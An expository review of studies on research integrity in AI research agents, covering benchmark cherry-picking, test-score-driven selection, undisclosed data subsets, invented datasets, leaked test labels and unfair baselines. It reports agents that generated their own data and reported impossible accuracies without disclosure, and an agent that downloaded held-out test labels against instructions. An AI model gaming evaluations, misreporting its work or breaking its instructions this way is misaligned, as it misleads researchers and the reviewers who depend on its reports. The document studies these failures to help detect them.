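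Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list. It did so in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, and in 79.6% of 927 runs without previous scores. A random pick would produce that set once in 4,845 tries on average. This did no harm in the experiment, because the first four datasets on a shuffled list are a random sample. Lists outside the experiment are rarely shuffled, so the datasets such an agent picks will depend on the order the list's author chose.

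The prompt may have encouraged the agents to choose favourable benchmarks, since they had to justify their choices partly by "how they align with your algorithm's strengths". This wording can't explain the difference between the two conditions, but a request for a representative set might have led agents in both to choose fewer easy benchmarks.

Luo and colleagues also write that the agents "avoid selecting benchmarks where their own proposed methods happen to perform well". Their experiment can't show this, because both agents chose their benchmarks before running anything and had no results to go on. This part of the study also didn't test whether the agents would drop a dataset after a bad result, which would be a worse habit.

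### Reversing the test scores

A machine-learning project normally splits its data into three sets. The program learns from the training set, and the researcher compares versions of the program on the validation set and doesn't use the test set until the end. A researcher who picks the version with the best test score will report an inflated score, as will one who reports the best of several reruns, because the highest score is partly due to luck.

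Both systems try several candidate experiments and use a language model to decide which to develop or report. To find out whether test scores affect that decision, Luo and colleagues chose five candidates from each of 20 projects. Within each project, the candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. The researchers then made a copy with the test scores reversed, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A selector that ignores test scores would choose the same candidates from both versions, so a shift in the choices counted as a failure.

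They ran each project ten times per condition, which gave 200 choices in each column:

| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
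| 5 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems failed, but The AI Scientist v2 did much worse. In about half of the reversed trials, it chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores and the best test score. That pattern should worry a researcher because a program seldom does better on unseen data than on the data it learned from, and a bug is a likely explanation. Agent Laboratory still chose the top-ranked candidate more often than any other. It scores each candidate separately, while The AI Scientist v2 compares all five at once, but this may or may not explain the difference in their results.

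The experiment shows that test scores influence the choice, but not how much choosing this way inflates the scores in real papers. When validation and test scores agree, as they did in the original condition, selecting on either picks the same candidate. The inflation will be greatest when the candidates are close and their scores are noisy.

### Metrics, leaks and invented data

The other two tests found less cherry-picking. In one, the agents were careless about which results they reported, but they didn't cherry-pick. They could report two measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. Luo and colleagues mislabelled some test items so that one measure came out lower, and checked whether the agents left it out. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the prompt listed it first, including the ten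 where it was the lower one. When the prompt listed the colour measure first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and substituted measures of its own.

To detect agents that peeked at the test set, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of its labels. A program that has found the true rule should score 80% or 70%, and a much higher score suggests that it has seen the flipped labels. Neither agent peeked, but The AI Scientist v2 scored above this level in five of 20 runs, reporting 100% in three of them. It had used only part of the dataset or had generated a new one, and it didn't mention this in some of its papers. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs. It gave speed as the reason in its logs but didn't disclose the change in either paper.

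The scores from favourable benchmarks, selected runs and substituted metrics are all real, because a program ran on the stated data and got the stated score. A score on an undisclosed subset is also real, but the paper misdescribes the data behind it. The generated datasets count as fabrication. A program may have scored 100% on data that the agent made up, but if the paper presents this as a result on the supplied dataset, it reports an experiment that never took place.

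Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) began its account of the results with the impossible accuracies. They are the most alarming finding but also the easiest to catch, because anyone who knows the accuracy limit can see that 100% is wrong. Selecting among honest runs, by contrast, doesn't produce an impossible number that a reader could spot.

### Do newer agents still do this?

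Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments on newer systems, and the old rates are unlikely to hold for them. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) had several agents build a program to classify variable stars. The AI Scientist v2 came last with 63.4%, while an ordinary coding agent with a single prompt reached 80.9%.

More capable agents still select favourable results. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier agents simulated data containing no effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A valid test with the usual threshold would give a significant result 5% of the time. The agents reported one 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 98% of the time. The request for something compelling must have contributed, but people do make such requests.

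On data from a famous study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the data made that analysis look good, whereas Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time.

Peeking at test data may have become a bigger problem since 2025. Queen and colleagues had to exclude Kosmos from a protein benchmark because it had fetched the labels from the internet. An early run of their own agent also downloaded held-out test data against instructions. The agents that Luo and colleagues tested couldn't do this, because the answers to their newly invented puzzle weren't online. However, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the AI judge in *Into the Unknown* almost never flagged test-set leakage in papers by nine recent agents.

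### Why the log of the winning run looks perfect

In the earlier image classifier example, the agent trained with twenty seeds and reported only the best run. That run's log contains the code version, the seed, the settings and the score of 81.2%, and a reviewer who reruns the program with that seed will get the same score. The log could be identical if the agent had trained the classifier only once, with that seed, so only the other nineteen logs can reveal the selection.

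A provenance record can look just as clean, because it links the paper only to the selected log. To reveal the selection, the record would need to include the choice itself as an activity that used all twenty logs.

Even when the alternatives are recorded, it can be hard to tell a good choice from a lucky one. *ProbeAudit* (Guo, 2026) studied how to audit an agent's choice of its next experiment, where one option may look most informative only because of noise between seeds. As a check, the study included a simple program that deliberately chose the option it estimated to be least informative. With 96 trial runs for each option, the most sensitive audit refuted 121 of the program's 960 choices and could not settle the other 839.

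### Reviewing with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues then measured how much the fuller record helps a reviewer. Their reviewer was a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and not a person. For each of the four faults they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The model judged every project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code. "Caught" is the share of faulty projects it flagged, and "false alarms" the share of sound ones:

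| Fault | Paper only: correct | Caught | False alarms | With logs and code: correct | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 67% | 52% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 47% | 56% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 42% | 44% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection among runs | 53.5% | 32% | 25% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 47% | 44% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

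The model did about as well as random guessing when it had only the paper. When it had the files too, it caught twice as many cases of selection among runs and raised hardly any more false alarms.

The large gain for data leakage is partly an artifact of the test's design. The agents hadn't leaked any data, so Luo and colleagues planted the fault by editing the code and logs. If they left the papers unchanged, a reviewer with only the paper had no evidence of the leakage. The researchers also planted some cases of metric misuse.

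Benchmark selection and selection among runs are therefore the fairer tests, with gains of 15 and 16.5 points. Luo and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four faults, but the same kind of test on the published accuracies gives about 0.002 for benchmark selection and 0.001 for selection among runs. That is still good evidence that the files helped. The published prompt for selection among runs ends by asking whether the paper involves data leakage, apparently a copying mistake, so the model might have done better at spotting that fault with a cleaner prompt.

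The comparison can't show whether the logs or the code helped more, because the model got both together. Queen and colleagues' results suggest that code alone doesn't help human reviewers much when they have little time. They planted errors in a paper written by an agent and gave reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers with the paper and code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. Four others, who also had an AI assistant that could search the full record of the run, found an average of 3.5.

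In a separate test without people, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for claims that Queen and colleagues had altered to exaggerate results. Its F1 score, which combines the share of altered claims it found with the share of its flags that were correct, rose from 0.27 with the report alone to 0.97 with the record. Both tests used claims that contradicted the record, and these are the errors that are easiest to catch with a record. The tests are weaker evidence about conclusions that go too far without contradicting any file.

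### Should conferences require full logs?

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every paper an AI system produces, and actively audit them. The case for this is strong, at least for selection among runs, because reviewers can barely detect it otherwise and saving the files takes little effort.

Reading the logs and code takes a lot of work. Queen and colleagues write of "millions of lines of logs and code" in a long project. Rasheed and colleagues argue that a system isn't auditable at all if reviewers have to reconstruct its reasoning from logs by hand, because that takes nearly as much work as redoing the research. A conference with thousands of submissions would have to use automated auditors.

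Those auditors make mistakes. If the four checks err independently at the false-alarm rates in the table, about 77% of papers with none of the faults would set off at least one alarm. Newer models should do better, but the choice of auditor would still matter. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge regrade 30 papers from *Into the Unknown*, and the second judge passed twice as many as the first. An alarm is a good reason for a person to look at a particular file, but not to reject a paper.

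The rule would also apply only to authors who admit that an agent did the work. Several research agents are closed commercial products, and their owners may not want to hand over a full record of how they operate.

Keeping the test set away from the agent prevents some of this and takes less work than reading logs. In the set-up that *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes, the agent can't see the test data, and a separate agent computes the score with standard code. The first agent can still try many versions, but it can't choose between them by test score. This doesn't stop an agent from choosing easy benchmarks.

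### What a complete log leaves out

A researcher can run the same agent ten times and submit only the best paper. The log submitted with it may be complete and accurate, but the conference receives nothing from the other nine runs. An author could also edit a log to remove a fault, since logs are text files and Luo and colleagues edited some to insert faults.

A habit such as choosing the first four datasets on a list is hard to detect from a single log, which shows only one list and one choice, perhaps with a plausible reason. Luo and colleagues needed hundreds of runs with shuffled lists to establish the pattern.

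Gunsilius and colleagues turn this kind of repetition into a correction. Once an agent has settled on an analysis, they rerun the agent on random subsets of the data and count how often it chooses that analysis again. They then divide its rate on subsets where the analysis looks at least as favourable as it first did by its rate overall. If *p* is the original p-value and λ is this ratio, Bayes' rule gives

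corrected p = λ × p

If an agent chooses its analysis regardless of the results, its λ is 1 and its p-value does not change. A λ of 2 doubles a p-value of 0.03 to 0.06, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The method doesn't rely on the agent's account of itself, which is an advantage. In an application to data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis again 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. That attempt at restraint would probably have reassured a reviewer reading the log. However, the correction requires many more runs of the agent, and it works only if the same version is still available and the instructions didn't depend on the data.

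## Unequal budgets behind a claimed advantage: the Personas project

A comparison can mislead even if the agent ran each method once and reported both scores, because one method may have had more training, data or parameters. In the Personas project, the other case study by Kirgis and colleagues, an agent corrected what looks like a mistake of this kind. Its headline claim about steering a language model's personality no longer held when it gave a rival method the same training budget.

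### Two ways to steer a model

The research question came from a team that included David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who later graded the agent's paper. The team wanted to know whether a model's "persona", its stable habits of behaviour, can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, a researcher can fine-tune a model on cheerful text and subtract the old weights from the new ones. The difference is a "cheerful" direction, which the researcher can scale up, scale down or combine with others.

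Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control traits such as "evil", and steering typically adds or subtracts such a pattern. *Persona cartography*, a post about the human team's own project, says that such methods are cheap but brittle, and that fine-tuning may be more robust but is expensive and inflexible.

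The two approaches can also differ in capacity, roughly how many numbers they can adjust. A steering vector for one layer has a few thousand numbers, while fine-tuning every weight of a 7-billion-parameter model adjusts seven billion. If fine-tuning controls a trait better, weights may be a better place to intervene, or fine-tuning may just have had more numbers to adjust.

The agent also knew which approach its clients favoured, because its instructions called for a weight-based method and described activation steering as "flawed for a variety of reasons".

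### The claim before and after the test

The agent had planned to explore three methods over about 42 hours, but it settled on the first after five hours, when it saw basic positive results. It had also planned to claim that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviours, but dropped the claim after an early test showed no effect. It then repeated its negative finding on several sizes of Qwen model and on Llama 3.

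The agent's draft scored 3 out of 10 in its first blind review, so the agent ran stronger experiments that the reviewer had asked for. It then tested a rival steering method on three A100 GPUs with an identical training budget. According to the timeline that Kirgis and colleagues published, this test "overturns the paper's headline claim".

The timeline doesn't quote the claim, but Africa's review of the finished paper suggests what it was. In Africa's reading, the paper's main result had become an admission that weight space "isn't better over activation space" once both methods have the same capacity. The earlier claim was presumably that changing weights controls traits better than steering activations does. Neither document includes scores or describes the comparison behind that claim, so it is unclear how large the apparent advantage was and which inequality produced it. The agent may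 not have tested a serious rival before the equal-capacity comparison.

Two methods with the same training budget can also differ in capacity, since they can train for the same number of GPU-hours while adjusting very different numbers of parameters. The agent may have matched both budget and capacity, but a reader who knows only that one was matched can't assume the other was.

The corrected result, that changing weights isn't better when capacity is matched, doesn't show that the methods are equally good. Showing that would take a precise measurement of the difference. The result also leaves open whether changing weights works better when each method is its natural size. If the main attraction of weights is that there are so many of them, matching capacity removes a real advantage along with the confound. Someone choosing a method might prefer a comparison that lets each one be any size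 within a limit on cost.

The agent deserves credit for running the experiment that could refute its claim and for accepting the result. A reviewer that saw only the manuscript probably prompted it to do so. But the paper had little left to contribute. The agent's own final review found "no clear positive control claim, only a measurement claim". During the deadline extension, the agent spent nine hours testing another new method, which also failed.

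Africa added that the agent had missed the point of the human team's paper, which was partly to build a space of traits that researchers could search when training future personas. That aim doesn't depend on beating activation steering, so the agent could have made a contribution without winning the comparison.

### Twice the training steps

Suppose a baseline scores 80.0% after 10,000 training steps, and an agent's new method scores 81.5% after 20,000. The agent reports a gain of 1.5 points. Suppose also that doubling the steps would, by itself, have raised the baseline's score by 2 points:

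| | 10,000 steps | 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80.0% | 82.0%, but nobody ran it |
| New method | Unknown, because nobody ran it | 81.5% |

The reported gain is the sum of the method's effect at 20,000 steps and the effect of the extra training:

81.5 − 80.0 = (81.5 − 82.0) + (82.0 − 80.0) = −0.5 + 2.0

So the new method is half a point worse than the baseline at 20,000 steps. Which method is better at 10,000 steps depends on how much the new one gains from doubling the steps. If it also gains 2 points, it would have scored 79.5% at 10,000 steps and trailed by half a point there too. If it learns quickly and then levels off, it might gain only 1 point, in which case it would have scored 80.5% and led by half a point.

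Half a point is also small compared with the variation between seeds. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.8 points, as in the image-classifier example, the agent would need about forty seeds per method to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. With a few seeds, it could say only that the lead disappeared at equal steps, which is enough to reject the claim of an improvement.

Both logs in this example are genuine and complete. Training for 10,000 or 20,000 steps is ordinary, so a checker that examines one run at a time has nothing to flag. A reviewer who opens both files can see that the step counts differ but can't tell how much this mattered, because the 82.0% figure isn't in any file.

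Confounded comparisons are harder to settle than many other faults because the existing results may not contain the necessary evidence. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) found that the evidence of most failures was already in the agent's own run directory, but the Personas agent had to run a new experiment to get it.

### Which budget to match

"The same budget" can mean several things. Each suits a different kind of claim, and each leaves something else free to vary:

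| What both methods get | Good for a claim about | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | How much a method learns from each update | Computation and examples per step |
| Total computation | How well a method uses computing power | Hours, if one method is easier to run in parallel |
| Wall-clock time | What a user can have by a deadline | Number of machines, quality of the code |
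| Training data | Learning when data are scarce | Passes through the data, computation |
| Adjustable parameters | The design of a model as opposed to its size | Computation, if one model uses its parameters repeatedly |
| Tuning trials | How easily a method can be made to work | Cost of a trial, number of settings to tune |
| Computation per answer | The quality of a system in use | Cost of training it |

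Matching one budget can unbalance another. Suppose each step of a new method takes 1.5 times as much computation as a baseline step, and the new method leads by 1 point at equal steps. At equal computation, it gets only two thirds as many steps. If each doubling of steps is worth 2 points, the loss is

2 × log₂(1.5) ≈ 1.2 points

and the 1-point lead becomes a deficit of about 0.2. Both comparisons are correct, but only the one at equal steps supports a claim that the method learns more per step, and only the one at equal computation says anything about efficiency. Epoch AI's correction of Sol's result from 35% to 15% of the human gain was partly a switch of this kind, to similar wall-clock times.

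*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) describes the same problem with budgets of money and time. Code evolution uses a language model to rewrite programs over many rounds in search of a better one. The paper compares ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate code evolution system, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. The first simple method, sampling many programs and keeping the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second, which also showed the model some earlier working programs, did so on six.

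ShinkaEvolve took about ten hours per problem, while the simple methods took one to three because they are easier to run in parallel. This difference makes the simple methods look even better. But if they had been slower, a user with a deadline could have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same $20 budget. ShinkaEvolve was also run only once per problem because of the expense, so the count of wins is less certain than the budgets.

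A comparison can match the number of attempts and still give one side a head start. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of AI-written programs for managing mobile networks, every search variant got 64 proposals from the same model, but some variants began with supplied programs. The paper discloses that the budget for those variants covers only the additional search. *FML-bench* (2026) gave six research agents the same model and 100 steps per run. This is a sensible way to compare search strategies, but one agent's step can still use more compute than another's.

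### Computation at test time

A method can also get its advantage after training, by doing more work on each answer. In a three-day carbon-forecasting run in *Automating ML for Science*, Codex combined predictions from about 60 to 80 models. This cut the error on validation data by 37% but raised the time needed from seconds to minutes. The improvement came from blending many models, so it would be weak evidence that any one of them was better than the baseline. (On the held-out test data, Codex did 25% worse than the baseline anyway.)

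Another task in the same study was to predict the flow of electricity through a grid quickly. On small grids, a conventional solver gives the exact answer, so an agent could get a nearly perfect score just by calling it. The researchers therefore used a much larger grid for the three-day runs, with a metric that penalised slow submissions.

Codex then combined a neural network with a few steps of the solver and cut the error by 99.5%, compared with 88% for Claude Opus, which used a network alone. Their budgets were similar when the systems handled one case at a time, with Codex's taking about 85 milliseconds and Claude's 68. In batches, Codex's took about 54 milliseconds per case and Claude's 3.3, a sixteenfold difference. That difference matters to a grid operator who has to screen a million scenarios, though one who needs a single answer at a time might reasonably ignore it.

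### Tuning

Most methods have settings that someone has to choose, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. A research agent tends to try many settings for its own method, because it is trying to get that method to work, but runs the baseline only once, with default settings. The extra trials give the new method better settings and more chances to score well by luck.

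*Automating ML for Science* includes a useful control for this. Claude Opus 4.6 first tried to improve published models by any means. In a separate run with the same eight GPUs and 12 hours, it could only adjust settings that the published model already had. The table shows the percentage improvement over the published model, with the average of four runs for the unrestricted agent:

| Task | How the original authors set the baseline | Any change | Tuning only |
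|---|---|---|---|
| DNA activity | Fixed settings | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| Dark-matter signals | Fixed settings | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Chemical mixtures | Searched for good settings | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Images of Mars | Searched for good settings | 45.9 | 4.3 |
| Power flow | Searched for good settings | 47.9 | 4.6 |
| Astronomical events | Tuned on validation data | 0.5 | 0.2 |

On the two tasks with untuned baselines, tuning alone produced almost half as much improvement as the unrestricted agent achieved. If an agent credited the whole 6.1% to a new design, much of that gain might have come from a better learning rate. On the three tasks whose baselines had already been tuned, tuning alone produced about a tenth of the unrestricted agent's improvement. The astronomy gains are too small to interpret. This is what one would expect if untuned baselines make new methods look better than they are, but there are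 only six tasks, with one tuning-only run each. In absolute terms, tuning helped most on two of the baselines that already had good settings.

Half of the 20 baselines in the testbed had fixed settings, so this situation isn't rare. The researchers also wrote optional instructions that tell an agent not to tune the baseline or run it with several seeds. Together with two other sets of instructions, these roughly doubled Claude Opus's average improvement. The instructions about the baseline make sense when the goal is the highest score, but an agent that followed them while writing a paper about which method is better would produce a confounded comparison.

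Human researchers have long done the same thing without instructions. Besides the work by Melis and colleagues on language models, a 2021 study by Andrychowicz and colleagues is a standard reference for gains that shrink or vanish once the baselines are properly tuned. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites it when defining a strong baseline as one tuned with at least as much care and compute as the new method. Gideoni and colleagues cite earlier work by Henderson and colleagues, who found that different implementations of the same reinforcement-learning method gave meaningfully different results, so even two papers that name the same baseline may not have compared against equally strong versions of it.

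Giving each method the same number of trials doesn't make tuning equal, though. ShinkaEvolve has tens of settings, while independent sampling has none beyond those the methods share, so there would be nothing to tune in its trials. An established baseline may also come with defaults that its developers spent years improving. Gideoni and colleagues handled this sensibly by tuning ShinkaEvolve slightly, which could only make their own simple methods look worse.

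### Objections to equal budgets

*EngiAgent* (2026), which presents a system of language-model agents for engineering problems, argues that equal budgets would unfairly penalise some methods because their architectures differ so much. It runs every system in its recommended configuration and reports time, tokens and cost. It also lets each competing system keep its own prompts, since domain hints are part of how those systems work.

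This is a good way to tell a buyer which complete system to use, but it is less useful for finding out why one system wins. A cost report can show that one system spent twice as much, but not what the other would have scored with the same budget.

Prompts are a good test of the disagreement. Gideoni and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square includes expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with those hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. Someone comparing it with a method that lacked the hints might credit the search algorithm for the expert's knowledge. But six runs are weak evidence. Even if the hints made no difference, four successes in six runs would include all three runs with hints one time in five.

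The hints can therefore stay if the claim is only that the product finds better packings, but a claim that the search algorithm is more efficient requires giving them to every method or to none.

Public leaderboards have the same ambiguity. According to *MARS* (2026), the agents on one leaderboard for machine-learning competitions use different language models and hardware. Some have a 12-hour limit, and another has 24 hours plus an expert knowledge base. *MARS* therefore compares its agent with two others on the same kind of machine and without an outside knowledge base. A high place on the leaderboard may be a fair reason to choose an agent, but it is poor evidence that the agent's search strategy is better.

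### What a reviewer should compare

A reviewer with access to the files should start by comparing the two configurations. A program can list every setting that differs, and the agent should be able to explain each difference as part of the method. In the doubled-steps example, the list would contain the new component and the number of steps, but only the new component is part of the method. A reviewer who has only the manuscript can ask for the same list. Papers often leave out the necessary measurements. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) found that none of the papers introducing ten training methods covered all three of repeated evaluation, training failures and measured compute.

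Tuning records are harder to reconstruct. The reviewer needs to know how many settings the agent tried for each method, over what ranges, and which data it used to choose between them. The deep-learning textbook gives a model sentence for reporting this, in which every algorithm gets 30 validation runs before a final test with fixed settings. If the agent copied the baseline's score from a published paper, there may be no tuning record. Gideoni and colleagues had this problem with Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, whose budget was unknown and probably much higher than theirs. They listed its results for reference but left them out of the comparison.

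The most informative extra run is usually an ablation that removes only the new component. In the doubled-steps example, this means training without the component for 20,000 steps, which is the missing baseline run. If the component contains extra layers, deleting it also makes the model smaller, so the agent should replace it with ordinary layers of the same size.

Africa asked for a similar control in the Personas project. The agent had compared its trait directions with random ones. Africa also wanted them compared with the weight changes from fine-tuning on general instructions, which doesn't push the model towards any particular trait. Without that comparison, some of what looked like the structure of personality might have come from fine-tuning in general.

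The trait measure could also favour one method. The agent fine-tuned models on text typical of a trait, then scored them mainly by how often they used words typical of that trait. Africa warned that this might inflate the apparent control. A method that learned from such text would have an advantage over one that didn't, even if both had the same number of parameters, training steps and tuning trials.

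## Comparing against a baseline that does not work: four autonomous paper projects

Giving both methods equal budgets doesn't make a comparison fair if one of them is broken. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have language models take a machine-learning idea all the way to a paper. In one, the agents tested a new method against a baseline that scored 95% below established results, and reported success.

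### The pipeline and its four projects

Six agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shared a file directory. The first combined two published papers into a research idea. The others wrote hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated the output, decided what to revise, and outlined the paper. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote and ran the code, then turned the outline into a manuscript. Both companies have since released much stronger models.

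Trehan and Chopra chose which ideas to pursue, after asking the authors of the source papers for feedback, and stopped most failed experiments themselves.

Two of the projects involved world models, networks that learn to predict what will happen next in an environment so that an agent can practise on the predictions. A third involved jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules.

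| Project | Idea | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MARL-1 | Teach agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi | Failed during coding. Claude Code wrote simplified prototypes and kept going back to an unmaintained library |
| WM-1 | Combine a world model with a search through possible futures | Failed at evaluation. The test was too easy to separate the methods |
| WM-2 | Train a world model on a vision model's representation of images instead of on pixels | Failed at evaluation. The baseline was broken |
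| AS-1 | Detect jailbreaks by how much a model's answers vary in meaning | The detector failed, and the agents wrote a paper about why |

The jailbreak paper was a borderline acceptance at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI first authors. The human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers gave it 4 out of 6, and the third AI reviewer gave it 6. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference accepted 48 of 253 complete submissions. One of its AI reviewers was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind the six agents. Gemini gave submissions an average score of 4.23, while GPT-5 gave them 2.30. The paper also passed a code audit, though an AI agent did the auditing, according to Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* page.

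Four attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With one success, the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 81%. Trehan and Chopra also picked the jailbreak idea because it looked easy to carry out, so its success doesn't show that their pipeline had improved.

### A tie between two methods that could not learn

The baseline in WM-2 was Dreamer, a well-known method for learning from images by trial and error. Dreamer has a world model, a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, and an actor that learns to choose actions the critic rates highly. The world model learns partly by reconstructing images pixel by pixel. The agents proposed a variant, SALVO, which would instead reconstruct the representation that a vision-language model such as CLIP gives to each image. They hoped the world model would then learn less irrelevant detail.

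The test task was CartPole-SwingUp, in which the actor moves a cart to swing a hinged pole upright and keep it there. Claude Code rewrote Dreamer in a different programming framework and made several mistakes. Most seriously, it gave the critic dummy rewards of zero instead of the real ones.

The critic's estimate for a situation *s* is the reward it expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

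V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. If every reward is zero, V(s) is zero for every situation and gives no basis for choosing one action over another. The quality of the world model then makes no systematic difference to how well the pole stays up.

The plan also called for training on a fixed set of recordings of random behaviour, but Dreamer needs to collect new experience as it improves. Random movements rarely balance a pole, so even with the real rewards, the baseline would have seen few examples of success.

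The agents tested their hypothesis anyway. The one running the experiment reported "Hypothesis successfully validated!" because SALVO matched the baseline's performance. The scores may well have matched, since two methods that can't learn a task will tend to do equally badly. The run also showed a mean absolute error of exactly zero, presumably because rewards that are always zero are easy to predict.

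Suppose a working Dreamer scores 800 on this task. A baseline 95% below that scores 40. If SALVO also scores 40, it matches the baseline. If it scores 80, it doubles the baseline's score but is still 90% below a working Dreamer. Neither result is evidence of whether SALVO's representation is better than pixels.

The experiment is not evidence against SALVO either. Claude Code had added a command that stopped SALVO's new error signal from reaching the part of the world model it was meant to train, so fixing the rewards alone would not have made the test valid. There was some other reason to doubt the idea. An author of one of the source papers had told Trehan and Chopra about trying a similar approach early on, and said that it can miss the fine detail needed for control.

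The evaluation agent rated the implementation's fidelity "Low" and concluded that a "broken experimental setup" had obscured any signal, so the claim never appeared in a paper. If it had, a reader with only the manuscript could have spotted the problem by comparing Dreamer's score with published ones, unless the paper gave SALVO's score only as a percentage of the baseline's. A reviewer with the logs could have seen that the rewards were all zero.

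Trehan and Chopra found that when their pipeline overlooked failures, the evaluation had often relied on summary reports written during the experiment instead of the raw logs. They recommend giving evaluators the raw output, which is sensible because a summary by the agent that ran the experiment can repeat that agent's mistake.

### Four baseline faults and how to find them

The Dreamer baseline was broken, but a baseline that runs perfectly well can also mislead. Here are four possible faults in the invented image-classifier example, where the baseline scored 80.1%:

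| Baseline | What happened | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | A bug kept the classifier from loading its starting weights | Reproduce its published score before making any comparison |
| Weak or untuned | The classifier works but has a poor learning rate | Tune it as much as the new method, and look up its best published score |
| Outdated | The classifier was the best available five years ago | Search for recent methods, and compare the results table with the related-work section |
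| Missing | The agent never tried softened labels, a simple existing remedy for overconfidence | List the simplest and strongest alternatives, and run them |

An agent should first check for a broken baseline, because a low baseline score makes the new method look good and the final results then give the agent no reason to look for a bug. A small shortfall from the published score may be harmless, since it could come from the choice of seed, a different data split, or a lucky published run. A shortfall of 95% is far too large for any of these explanations. A building-energy forecasting run, described in a later section, also had a broken baseline.

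A new method may still help even if the baseline it was compared with failed to reproduce its published score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. In most of them, the scores given for the models before training were so far below the official ones that it wasn't clear how much the training had helped. But if researchers tested a baseline badly, for instance by misreading correct answers, they may have tested the trained model just as badly, and some of the gain could be real. Measuring the real gain would require retesting both models in the same way.

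Unequal tuning, which came up in the Personas project, can have a large effect. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) tests whether models built for tables also work on features extracted from audio and other data. An earlier version of the analysis found gains of around 41 percentage points over an untuned linear baseline on three audio datasets. Against the strongest tuned baselines, the gains were 18.7, 18.0 and 7.3 points. On two of the datasets, the strongest baseline was XGBoost, a nonlinear model that combines decision trees, so the earlier comparison lacked this baseline as well as tuning.

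Human researchers often use weak baselines too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed to solve certain equations faster with machine learning than with standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the standard methods performed worse than they should have. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used a language model to collect results from 885 peer-reviewed papers on learning from networks of connected items. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly lower than it had in an earlier paper.

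That figure probably overstates the problem. The best of many published scores is partly due to luck, as with the best of ten reruns, and Ritzert acknowledges that some of the scores may come from incompatible set-ups. The rates were lower for a group of datasets with a maintained public leaderboard, which suggests that looking up published scores helps.

A score copied from another paper is a good check on a baseline run but a poor substitute for one. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026) recommends copying a score only when the data split, input features and tuning all match. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that design algorithms, uses no copied scores. On tasks that involve training, it reruns the existing algorithm with the same hardware, evaluator and twelve-hour budget as the agent's version, so that only the code differs. This shows whether the agent improved on the existing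 code under those conditions, but that code may be poorly tuned or out of date.

In the ResearchArena study, Zhang and colleagues found that all three agents tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when their own related-work sections mentioned newer ones. The agents' guidelines had told them to read the most recent papers first. They may have chosen older methods because these were easier to run or more familiar from training. Familiarity seems to have mattered in the Hanabi project, where Claude Code kept returning to the old library after being told to use another. A reader can catch this fault from the manuscript if the related-work section covers the newer methods.

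A missing baseline is harder to spot, because the reader has to think of a comparison that isn't in the paper. The human reviewer and one AI reviewer of the jailbreak paper wanted comparisons with stronger or different detectors, although the same AI reviewer called the existing baselines appropriate. Another AI reviewer found no significant weaknesses.

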